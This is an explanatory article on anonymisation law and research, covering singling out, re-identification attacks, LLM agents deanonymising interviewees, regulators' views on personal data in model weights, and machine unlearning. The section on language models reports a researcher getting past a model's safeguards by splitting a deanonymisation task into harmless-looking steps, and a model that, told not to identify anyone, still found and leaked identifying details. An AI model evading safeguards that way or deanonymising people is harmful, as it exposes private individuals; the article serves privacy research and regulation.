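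The same team's *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) recounts the official response. The health minister admitted that doctors could be identified but reportedly said that no patient information had been compromised. The privacy regulator concluded that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable" under Australian law, although the team had confidently re-identified several of them. The attorney-general tried and failed to make re-identification a crime. The regulator's conclusion would be hard to defend under the EDPB's draft, under which even a few exposed patients out of nearly three million would matter.

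### A formal account of singling out

In each of these cases, somebody found a description that fitted only one person in the data. Recital 26 of the GDPR calls this "singling out" and lists it among the means of identifying people, but doesn't define it. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) proposed a definition precise enough that one can prove whether a method of anonymising data prevents singling out.

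In one model of how an attacker isolates a person, a table describes n people drawn at random from a population. The publisher may release anything computed from the table, such as a blurred copy or a set of totals. An attacker who sees the release writes a yes-or-no test, such as "born on 15 March". If exactly one row of the original table passes the test, the attacker has isolated that row.

Isolating a row is too easy to count as a breach in itself. In a table of 365 people, the test "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with a probability of about 37%, and an attacker can write it without looking at the release. More generally, a test that fits a share w of the population isolates a row with probability

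n × w × (1 − w)^(n − 1).

A test written without seeing the release has the best chance of isolating exactly one person, about 37%, when it matches each of the n people in the data with probability 1/n. The chance falls towards zero as the test becomes more specific. A test for a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March should almost never isolate anyone. If an attacker can write tests that specific and succeed even 10% of the time, the release must have revealed information about the data. Cohen and Nissim call this predicate singling out ("predicate" is the mathematical term for a yes-or-no test). A method is secure against it if no attacker who sees the release can do significantly better than blind guessing with equally specific tests.

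k-anonymity is not secure in this sense. Suppose a hospital publishes a 5-anonymous table in which one group consists of five women aged 40 to 44 who live in the same postcode, had the same operation in the same month and take the same two drugs. Anonymising software tries to keep such descriptions detailed so that the data stays useful, and this one may fit almost nobody else in the country. The attacker adds an arbitrary condition that about one woman in five meets, such as a birthday between 1 January and 14 March. The chance that exactly one of the five meets it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4, or about 41%. The combined test is extremely specific, so it would almost never work as a blind guess, yet it isolates a patient about two times in five. For larger groups the probability falls towards 37% but no lower.

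Some software does worse because it describes each group by a range from one patient's exact values to another's. The ends of the range are real records, so an attacker can isolate them every time.

This result contradicts the EU Working Party's 2014 opinion, which concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise, may not. Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy prevents predicate singling out. They reject using the regulators' conclusions to define singling out, because the opinion offered no mathematical analysis to support them.

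The practical importance of the k-anonymity result is less certain. The attack in the proof fails more often than it succeeds, and the attacker can't tell whether it worked and doesn't learn the isolated woman's name. Under the EDPB's draft, a successful attack of this kind would be a reason to investigate further, like the unique answers in the cinema survey, but not proof that the data was personal. Cohen and Nissim describe isolation as a possible step towards greater harm, for example because it could help someone link the record to an outside source. They consider protection against isolation necessary but not sufficient for anonymity, partly because their attacker starts with no outside knowledge about the people in the table.

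Two releases can each be safe alone but unsafe together. In one proof of this, the first release is an encryption key computed from the first half of a table, and the second is the table's last row, encrypted with that key. Neither release alone reveals the data of the person in that row, but anyone with both can decrypt it. A large enough collection of ordinary counts can also reveal a person's data, even if each count is safe alone. An assessor who checks each release separately would approve all of them.

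*Anonymization*, a review of research in the field, notes that mathematical definitions such as differential privacy usually apply to the method that produced the data, while legal definitions apply to the data itself, often in light of its context. The mathematical guarantees hold wherever the data goes. A proof about the method can therefore support a legal claim that the data is anonymous, but a lawyer still has to explain how the proof supports the claim.

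### How common is re-identification?

The famous cases involve a few named people in datasets that cover hundreds of thousands or millions. Some researchers think these cases have led the public to overestimate the danger.

Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, re-examined the Weld case in 2012. According to IAPP (2012), the news service of an association of privacy professionals, his main objection was that the match relied on "the myth of the perfect population register". Cambridge had roughly 100,000 residents, but only about 54,000 were on the voter roll, so the hospital record could have belonged to an unlisted man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code. Sweeney could be sure of her match because Weld was famous and newspapers had reported his collapse at a public ceremony. With an ordinary patient, she would have had a plausible name but no easy way to confirm it.

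The rules have also changed, partly because of Sweeney's work. HIPAA's fixed list now rules out full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes. *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy* (Barth-Jones, 2016), a presentation to a US government advisory committee, collects three estimates of the share of Americans someone could identify from ZIP code, birth date and sex. The estimates are 87% (Sweeney's early work), 63% (a 2006 study) and 28% (a study Sweeney published in 2013). Barth-Jones argues that all three describe the risk before HIPAA and provide little information about data that complies with it.

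Khaled El Emam and colleagues made this criticism more broadly in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011). They found 14 published attacks, which had re-identified about a quarter of the records on average. But only two of the 14 were on data that had been de-identified according to an existing standard. One of those two was on health data, and it re-identified 0.013% of the records. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues similarly, praising Sweeney's work but denying that it is an indictment of de-identification.

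Sweeney has replied that demographic details were only her first example. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, she says that any unique combination of data can identify someone if it appears in both a de-identified dataset and one with names. She demonstrated this in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* with health records from Washington State, one of 33 US states that shared or sold such data. She searched for the records of people whose hospital visits had been reported in newspapers, and found them 43% of the time. The state then removed or restricted several of the fields she had used.

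*Risks to Patient Privacy*, a study of hospital data from Maine and Vermont, explains that such a match can expose the rest of a patient's record. A man who breaks his arm in a motorcycle crash may have a record that also includes codes for diabetes, alcohol and illegal drugs, and a journalist or neighbour who uses the crash to identify his record would see those codes too. Defenders of HIPAA can answer that states publishing their own hospital data did not have to follow its list, so these too were attacks on weakly protected records.

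Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye addressed the argument about incomplete registers and samples in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019). They used a sample to model how characteristics such as age, occupation and marital status occur together in a population. For each person in the sample, the model estimates the probability that nobody else in the population has the same characteristics. They concluded that 15 demographic characteristics would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, however incomplete. They did not name anyone, and an attacker would still need a source that lists the same 15 characteristics beside names. But a company can no longer assume that a match in its sample is probably a coincidence, because others can now calculate that probability.

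The critics are right that the headline cases don't measure the risk in carefully protected data. But two attacks are weak evidence that careful protection works, and the published record omits anyone who re-identifies people for blackmail or commercial gain and keeps quiet about it. A hospital may also find an average of 0.013% reassuring about its overall exposure, but that average is a poor guide to the risk for the patient who is easiest to find.

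### Language models as investigators

The Netflix method needs a table of ratings, and the AOL reporters had to read through searches themselves. Free text such as forum posts and interviews was safer in practice because matching it to a person took hours of skilled work. In 2025, a system called AutoProfiler used language models to work out personal details from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoProfiler's developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to link those details to real people. Language models that can search the web have since taken over that step too.

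Much of the evidence comes from 1,250 interviews, published by Anthropic in December 2025, in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details, and the interviewer told the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, chose the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and had a language model search the web for the publications. The model found the right publication in six cases. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, while a jointly written paper left a short list of candidates. Li got around the model's safeguards by dividing the task into steps that looked harmless.

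Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". On that account, Anthropic never relied on the data being anonymous, though a participant who trusted the interviewer's assurance might have done so.

Other teams got similar results from the same interviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six confirmed scientists, but neither team disclosed names, so nobody can tell whether they are the same six. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists and judged that they had succeeded with nine. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) traced 53 of all 1,250 interviews to a particular person or small group. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) counted 43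 matches, or 3.4%, after requiring the model to pick the same person in at least three of four runs. None of these teams had a list of the real names, so they could check a match only by its consistency and by comparing the details themselves.

To measure how accurately an AI agent could identify people, Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had revealed their identities by linking to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had not tried to hide their identities, and the researchers warn that their profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

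Wen and Li had a model write 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models named 47–48% of the interviewees. Professors were the easiest group to identify, because universities and journals publish so much about them, and actors were the hardest. Three models could name 15–28% of the interviewees without web search, because the outside information needed for the match was already in their weights from training.

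A model's confidence can also show which of its answers to trust. For the six strongest models, 89–97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. That is well above the accuracy expected from lucky guesses, which the legal tests disregard.

High accuracy in an experiment may not carry over to a search in which most targets have no match. Suppose a method names half the people who are in a database and gives a false name for 1% of those who aren't. If an attacker tries it on 10,000 people, of whom only 100 are in the database, it will produce 50 correct names and 99 wrong ones. An attacker can reduce the share of wrong names by accepting only the most likely matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could identify about 9% of the accounts that did while keeping 90% of its answers correct.

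The wrong answers do harm too. In Wen and Li's experiment, when a model's search results included the right person but its answer was wrong, the answer was usually another real person. That other person could then be blamed for opinions that someone else gave in confidence.

### Tests built on known attacks

Most of the organisations that released these datasets had tried to prevent some form of identification. The Massachusetts commission removed names, AOL replaced usernames, and the Australian government encrypted identity numbers. In each case, the attacker used information the organisation had left in the data.

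Lermen and colleagues showed how far such a check can mislead when they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They first used an adapted version of the Netflix method, then a series of language models that summarised each account, searched for similar ones and compared the best candidates. With both methods set so that 99% of the answers would be correct, the older one found 0.1% of the people and the newer one found 45.1%. Someone who had tested the accounts with only the older method could have accurately reported that it identified almost nobody, even though the accounts were just as exposed to the newer one.

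The choice of model makes a similar difference. Wen and Li used a standard tool to mask names and places in 143 interviews whose interviewees had already been identified by at least one model. GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, could still name 27% of the interviewees using web search. Kimi K3, a newer model with downloadable weights, could name 85%. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, but several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

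A test can also miss an identification if it checks only the names a model gives in its answers. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no correct names, so the instruction would have received a perfect score on such a test. But the model's web searches had still turned up the interviewee's name in 62% of cases, and nearly every refusal included details that could help someone else find the person.

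One successful attack is enough to show that data can identify someone, but a failed attack shows only that one method did not work with the information available at the time. A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if its assumptions hold for the data. The legal duty to reassess data as technology changes partly addresses this problem, but it is of limited use once the data is public, as AOL found.

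The risk of identification can grow even if the data and the method stay the same. For a seventh interview, Li's model reported with very high confidence that it had found the scientist's work, but the paper the scientist had described was apparently still under review. Li didn't count this as a success. Once the paper is published, anyone who repeats the search may be able to name its authors.

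## When a model is said to contain a person's data

The interview experiments showed that a model's weights can hold enough facts to name someone without a web search. If facts about a person can be recovered this way, the weights may be personal data. Anyone who keeps a copy would then have duties towards that person under the GDPR, and she could ask them to erase what the model holds about her.

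### Hamburg's answer and the EDPB's

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. A surname such as Okoro may become two or three tokens, and the weights reflect how tokens tend to occur together. In Hamburg's view, neither a token nor a statistical relationship between tokens points to a particular person in the way an IP address can. The authority knew that models sometimes produce personal data from their training data, but argued that this did not prove storage, because a model can also arrive at the same words by coincidence.

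On this view, the retired caretaker could complain about the chatbot's answers but would have no right to have anything erased from the model.

In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB when an AI model counts as anonymous, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB adopted its reply, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that December. The Board reasoned that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. Weights may look nothing like the training data and still retain information from it. If someone can extract that information by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous.

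This approach seems better than Hamburg's. Nobody could find Anna Berg by reading a compressed copy of the clinic's table, but anyone with the right software could restore her row. A model stores data much less reliably than a compressed file does, but that only makes extraction less likely to succeed.

Hamburg's paper was never binding, and a regulator would now find its general claim hard to maintain. The EDPB expects national authorities to take "utmost account" of its opinion when they investigate a model, and the opinion requires them to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The Hamburg authority could still find a particular model anonymous, but it would need evidence about that model. Courts can disagree with the EDPB, so a developer could still use Hamburg's argument as a defence.

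### Two conditions for an anonymous model

The EDPB first says that a model can't be anonymous if its developer designed it to provide personal data from its training. One of the Board's examples is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice so that it can mimic them. A small add-on trained to draw the famous actor's face would presumably fall into the same group. The case of a general image model is less clear. Its developer built it to depict whatever a user names rather than the actor in particular, and the Board doesn't explain how specific the design has to be.

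Any other model trained on personal data must meet two conditions. The likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so a single recoverable biography makes the whole model fail.

The first condition matters most for models that people can download. A developer may take measures to make a model less likely to reveal personal data in its answers, but the EDPB notes that these may do nothing to stop someone who has the weights from extracting that data. A regulator may therefore expect tougher testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

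Of the three anonymity criteria, the EDPB is mainly concerned with inference, including membership inference, because a model usually has no records that someone could isolate or link. It expects almost every model to need a thorough assessment. Its opinion uses the 2014 version of the criteria, but it tells regulators to use the most recent guidelines, so the 2026 version should replace the 2014 one once the Board adopts the final text.

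The developer has to produce the evidence. The EDPB lists what a regulator might examine:

- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it removed or pseudonymised personal data before training;
- whether the training method limits memorisation, for example through differential privacy;
- audits and code reviews showing that the developer built the model as planned;
- attack tests, with a record of who ran them, when and how thoroughly.

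The tests include membership inference, attempts to make the model repeat its training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses the model's behaviour to reconstruct training data, such as a recognisable face.

No item on the list is decisive. The Board also warns that when a model withstands well-known attacks, this is evidence only that it resists those attacks. A stronger attack may still succeed, as the newer one did in the Hacker News experiment.

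If the developer's documents don't convince the regulator that its measures worked, the regulator can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model. But if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data and can prove that it then made the model anonymous, according to the EDPB the GDPR would not apply to later use of the model that involves no personal data, and the original breach should not make that use unlawful.

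### Signs of memorisation

The Board left the practical details to others. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (5 January 2026), by the French regulator CNIL, explains how a developer should make the assessment. The developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorised personal data. The table lists the main signs, and "fine-tuning" there means further training on a smaller, specialised dataset.

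| Sign | Why it matters | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Names, faces, voices or exact birth dates in the training data | Whatever the model memorises may identify someone | Delete, generalise or pseudonymise them |
| Rare or unusual records | Models tend to memorise these first | Remove or combine them |
| Repeated records | Repetition encourages memorisation | Remove exact and near duplicates |
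| Many weights for the amount of data | The model can capture individual details as well as general patterns | Use a smaller model |
| No formal privacy guarantee in training | A single record can have too much influence | Use differential privacy |
| Personal data used in fine-tuning | Models can memorise at this stage too | Anonymise the data first |

The CNIL gives the example of a model trained to recognise household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data have a particular appliance, the model may give noticeably higher confidence scores for those homes than for other homes that have it. Someone who compares the scores can work out which homes supplied the data, although the model was never meant to reveal anything about its training.

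One strong sign of memorisation can make testing necessary. A model that shows none of the signs may still have memorised data, and so may one that repeats no training data in a quick test. The CNIL concludes that the developer of a language model trained on unedited internet text must run attack tests.

### Easy attacks first

The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital wants a language model to help doctors write reports, so it trains one on public text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. In the first tests, simple questions extract personal data that came from the public text.

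That already shows that the model is not anonymous. Harder attacks can't overturn this finding, but they can show how serious the problem is. They may reveal that the medical reports are better protected than the public text, and the hospital can then choose its safeguards accordingly. The hospital can also stop testing here, but it must then assume that the reports are as easy to extract as the public text.

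The order makes sense for a developer who expects to find a person's data in the model. It is less helpful to one who hopes to show that the data is absent, because they must first try every method reasonably likely to be used to find it.

### The model and the system around it

A chatbot includes more than its model's weights, so the CNIL assesses the model first and then, if the model is not anonymous, the system that people use. A system based only on an anonymous model is anonymous too. If the model is not anonymous, the system's provider may still be able to show that users have no realistic way to get personal data out of the system.

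The provider must make it impossible for users to reach the model directly or recover it through the service. It can also restrict who uses the service, alter the answers and watch for attacks. The CNIL always requires testing for a system of this kind, although testing is optional for some models. Contracts that forbid misuse can support these measures but can't replace them.

If the system passes the tests, its use may fall outside the GDPR even though the weights still contain personal data. The caretaker's chatbot could pass without any change to the model. It might then be accurate to certify that the service does not disclose her data, but it would be false to certify that the model does not contain it. The company behind the image model can't do the same for its downloadable weights, because anyone can run them without its filters.

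A provider may also reach the wrong conclusion, or a new attack may make a correct one out of date. The CNIL therefore recommends checking the assessment regularly. If somebody does extract personal data, the provider must consider whether this is a data breach, and must notify the regulator within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk. The provider may escape liability if it tested and documented the model properly, could not have foreseen the new technique and responded correctly. In serious cases, the CNIL may still order the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

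### What happens to an erasure request

A person whose data is in a model that isn't anonymous can ask for the data to be erased, but someone has to find it first. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the CNIL accepts that a developer generally can't locate everything a model has memorised about one person, and suggests that the developer ask the person for help. The caretaker could supply the address of the local-history page or a prompt that makes the chatbot repeat her biography, and the company could then test the model with a set of carefully chosen prompts.

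The check can produce both false positives and false negatives. If the chatbot searches the web before answering, her biography may come from the search rather than the weights. The model may also have memorised the page even if the chatbot produces nothing. When the company cannot tell whether the model has memorised her data, the CNIL recommends telling her that it may have.

The CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy, because it can erase data "at the heart of the model". The developer can handle many requests in one round of retraining. It normally has one month to respond to a request, which can be extended by two more, and it can use filters until the next version is ready.

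If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can rely on filters for longer, provided it shows that nobody can get around them. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect personal data in answers and replace it with pseudonyms. Its second choice is a list of people who have exercised their rights. Such a list can reveal who is on it. If a chatbot discusses every caretaker at a school except one, a user may guess that she asked for her data to be removed and therefore that it was in the training set.

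Filters leave the data in the model, so a company can, at least for now, comply with an erasure request without erasing anything from the weights. That may be a reasonable compromise between the person's rights and the cost of retraining, but it means a record of compliance is not evidence that the data was removed.

The CNIL also allows some refusals. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm its disclosure could do against the cost and difficulty of the remedy, and gives two examples:

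- A public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that correctly tells users about the official roles of such people. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
- An insurance model trained on real cases reveals how much money one claimant received. The developer had not made the model anonymous because that would have harmed its performance. It must in principle offer the claimant a solution.

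The caretaker's position is closer to the claimant's, because she has no public role and her illness is more sensitive than a politician's job title. The company might still avoid immediate retraining, but it would struggle to justify doing nothing. The CNIL also warns developers that better unlearning methods may oblige them to grant requests they can refuse today.

### Two courts on whether weights contain a work

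Judges in copyright cases have faced a similar question, because a claimant may need to show that a model's weights contain a copy of a song or photograph. In 2025, judges in Munich and London gave different answers.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies after its lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and received altered but recognisable lyrics. Where the lawyers used customised versions of the chatbot, they had turned off web search. OpenAI replied, in an argument close to Hamburg's, that no identifiable piece of data in the model embodied any song, and that a particular sequence of words had a probability only once somebody entered a prompt.

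LG München I rejected that argument in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The court compared the originals with the chatbot's responses to simple prompts and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics. It was enough that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters and that someone could make them perceptible again, so GEMA did not have to point to a separate record inside the weights.

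German scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026) cites one who finds it convincing at its core and another, Alexander Peukert, who objects that the parameters do not represent any particular work. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). By then the same judges had reached a similar conclusion about the music generator Suno.

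Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. After Getty dropped its claim about the model's training, the remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. The judge found that it was not, concluding that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

The judges in this case and the Munich one were considering different evidence, though their rulings seem to contradict each other directly. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty had not argued that the model stored its pictures. Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. The judge therefore did not need to decide what someone determined to extract a picture could recover. Her description can't be true of every picture Stable Diffusion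 trained on, since the model can reproduce some of them.

Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The EU's Court of Justice may also influence this area of law. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright. That suggestion doesn't address the model's weights.

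Neither ruling decides when weights contain personal data. Copyright protects the way a work is expressed, while the GDPR covers any information about a person. A chatbot that described the caretaker's illness in new words would copy nothing from the local-history page but would still disclose her data. The Munich court's method of proof is more relevant, because regulators also have to judge what a model contains from what people can get out of it.

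### A true answer by luck

Suppose the caretaker's biography was never in the training data. The model learned her name and job from a school newsletter that did not mention her health. A user gives her name, age and occupation and asks what illness she has. She has arthritis, and the model answers "arthritis" because the condition is common among older people who have done physical work.

The answer is personal data because it is information about an identified woman, and it would be personal data even if it were wrong. Whether the weights contain her medical information is a separate question, which the EDPB doesn't answer consistently. In one passage of its opinion, the EDPB asks for evidence that no output relates to anyone whose data was used in training. If that passage is read literally, the model would fail because the newsletter was in its training data. So would almost any chatbot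 that gives an answer, right or wrong, about a person whose data it was trained on. If the newsletter had not been in the training data either, the same answer would not count against the model.

Elsewhere, the opinion's test is whether information from the training data remains in the weights. This test is more sensible, and it fits the 2026 draft guidelines, under which an inference doesn't count if it rests only on a general pattern. The CNIL also recognises that an answer may come from correlations in other people's data rather than memorisation. On this reading, the lucky guess doesn't show that the model contains information about her illness.

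A tester can't tell from one correct answer whether a model memorised a fact about a person or guessed it. Suppose 30% of people in a group have arthritis. A model that guesses that each of 1,000 people in the group has arthritis will be right about 300 times. A tester who counts every correct answer as a leak will report about 300 leaks when there are none.

The tester can ask the same question 100 times about the caretaker and 100 times about invented people with similar names, ages and jobs. If the model outputs "arthritis" about 30 times in both sets, it probably contains no specific information about her health. If it does so 95 times for her and 30 times for the others, it probably contains information about her, or about someone else with her name.

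The Munich judges could rely on the answers alone because song lyrics are long. Even a guesser with a 50% chance of getting each word right would get 20 words in a row only about once in a million attempts. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the judges in the Suno case ruled out random generation because the matches were so long and complex. The name of an illness is only one word, so it is easier to get right by chance, and a yes-or-no answer about a criminal record is easier still.

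How the chatbot arrived at its answer may not matter to the caretaker, because an employer who reads it could treat her differently either way. But the source of the answer affects which remedy would work. If the chatbot guessed, retraining it without the newsletter, which the CNIL considers the most effective remedy, could leave the answer unchanged. A filter could block the answer, even though the weights would contain no record of her illness to remove.

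## Three definitions of removal from a model

Developers may say they have removed something from a model whether they retrained it or only added a filter. "Removed" can mean that certain training data no longer influences the model, that nobody can read a concept from the model's internal representations, or that the model can't produce the concept. What developers can prove depends on which definition they use.

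### No influence from the training data

Retraining the model from scratch without the examples to be removed (the "forget set") is the surest way to end their influence. Researchers call this the "gold standard", and any unlearning method that uses less computation should give the same result.

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce models with different weights, which can answer the same prompt differently. Retraining equivalence therefore requires every possible outcome to be exactly as likely after unlearning as after retraining without the removed data.

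Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proposed an approximate version called certified removal. For every set S of possible models, it requires

P[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × P[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is roughly the chance that this limit fails. Guo and colleagues set δ to 1 in 10,000 in their experiments.

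S could be the set of all models that answer "arthritis" when asked about the caretaker's health. Suppose retraining without her page produces such a model 2% of the time. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, unlearning can produce one at most 2.2% of the time. The limit rises to 5.4% with ε = 1 and to 99% with ε = 5.

ε also limits how well an observer can tell a model produced by unlearning from one produced by retraining. If a coin toss decides which of the two models the observer receives and δ = 0, the observer will guess correctly with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

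| ε | Best possible odds | Most often the observer can be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99% |

These are upper limits, and a real observer may fall well short of them. A developer who certifies removal at ε = 5 may have removed the data thoroughly, but hasn't proved much.

### Differential privacy

The inequality comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing results computed from personal data. A method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

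Suppose the clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have asthma. One patient can change that number by at most 1, and the usual method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published number will be off by 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters if 2,000 of 6,000 patients have asthma, but it makes the number useless for a clinic with four patients.

A developer can train a model in a similar way, by limiting how far each example can shift the weights and adding noise to the shifts. Guo and colleagues note that the developer can then answer a removal request without changing the model, because training without the person's record would have been about as likely to produce it. But the guarantee is weaker for a person who appears in several records. If ten websites copied the caretaker's page, ε = 0.1 for a single record becomes ε = 1 for all ten.

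Differential privacy is a stricter standard than removal because it protects everyone in advance, including people who never ask to be removed. It can also greatly reduce accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained networks to read house numbers in photographs, with a guarantee covering ten removals at ε of about 0.1. A fully private network got 22.7% of the digits right. When they trained only the earlier layers privately and used certified removal for the last one, accuracy was 71.2%.

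### Retraining only part of a model

Sharded training reduces the computation needed for exact removal. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. To remove a record from the seventh shard, the developer retrains only the seventh model. In SISA, the best-known version, the developer also trains on each shard slice by slice and saves a copy of the model after every slice, so retraining can start just before the slice that contained the record. The result is equivalent to retraining all 20 models without the record, with ε and δ both zero.

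*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) notes that the saved copies take up a lot of storage, and that accuracy can suffer because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Duplicates of a record are a problem here too, since ten copies of the caretaker's page, scattered at random over 20 shards, would land in about eight of them. The developer also has to plan for removal from the start. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can apply the method afterwards to a model such as Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained without it.

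### Certified removal for simple models

Guo and colleagues worked mainly with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an example by a weight and add up the results. Training looks for the weights that minimise the loss, a measure of the model's errors. For these models the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing an example changes the bowl slightly, and the developer can estimate where the new lowest point lies:

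new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ measures the removed example's pull on the weights, and H describes the curvature of the loss without that example. For some simple models this step reaches the new minimum exactly, but usually it only gets close.

A model that nearly matches one retrained without an example can still reveal that the example was in the training data. Suppose one weight responds only to that example and would be zero without it. If unlearning shrinks the weight to 0.001, anyone who looks at it can tell that the example was in the data. Guo and colleagues therefore add a small random linear term to the loss during the original training, which hides the small error left by the unlearning update. Each removal adds to the error, and once the total exceeds a fixed limit, the developer has to retrain.

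They tested the method on a model that classifies photographs of scenes. It could handle more than 10,000 removals before the model needed retraining, and each removal was over 250 times faster than retraining, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The guarantee covered only the final layer, whose input features came from a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They treated those pictures as public data that nobody would ask to remove. People who ask to be removed from a generative model are usually in the equivalent of those billion pictures.

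The method also had to make its largest corrections for unusual examples, such as oddly drawn handwritten digits. That is unfortunate for someone like the caretaker, because models tend to memorise rare records first.

### Deep networks

A deep network's loss has many local minima rather than one, so training without a particular example might have ended at a different minimum, which a single update to the weights can't reach. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several attempts to extend certified removal to deep networks, many of which use noise.

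Noisy fine-tuning, which Koloskova and colleagues proposed in 2025, works for any model. The developer limits the overall size of the weights, then continues training on the retained data while adding random noise to every weight at each step. The noise masks the contribution of the forget set, but also much of the contribution of the other data. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) tested the method on a small network that sorts pictures into ten categories. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing, and 300 further training steps did not restore it.

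Dolgova and Stich add the noise to one block of weights at a time, which largely prevented the collapse in their tests on two sets of small images. They also replace a worst-case assumption about the starting weights with an estimate of how far the original model is from a retrained one. Their certificate depends on that estimate, which a developer can't check directly without retraining.

They argue against requiring a worst-case guarantee, meaning one that stays the same whatever model the unlearning method starts from. If a method met that requirement, kept accuracy high and was much faster than retraining, a developer could apply it to random weights and get a good model just as quickly. That would be a faster way to train from scratch, so the method couldn't have been faster than the best retraining.

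Their definition also has a loophole. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, and it sets no minimum accuracy. A method that replaced every weight with a random number would pass with ε = 0. Such a certificate therefore needs a separate statement of how well the model still works.

Other recent guarantees are narrower. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the example the developer wants to remove, but when training itself is noisy, its full guarantee covers only a simple linear model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, show that even a valid proof may not apply to the file a developer releases. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the errors can build up over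 many deletions. Their system calculates an upper limit on how much the file differs from the result of exact retraining, and holds the file back unless it can show that the limit is small enough. If the developer then converts the weights to another format, the new file must be checked again. Their largest test certified a simple final layer on top of a frozen model with three billion weights, but not the frozen model itself.

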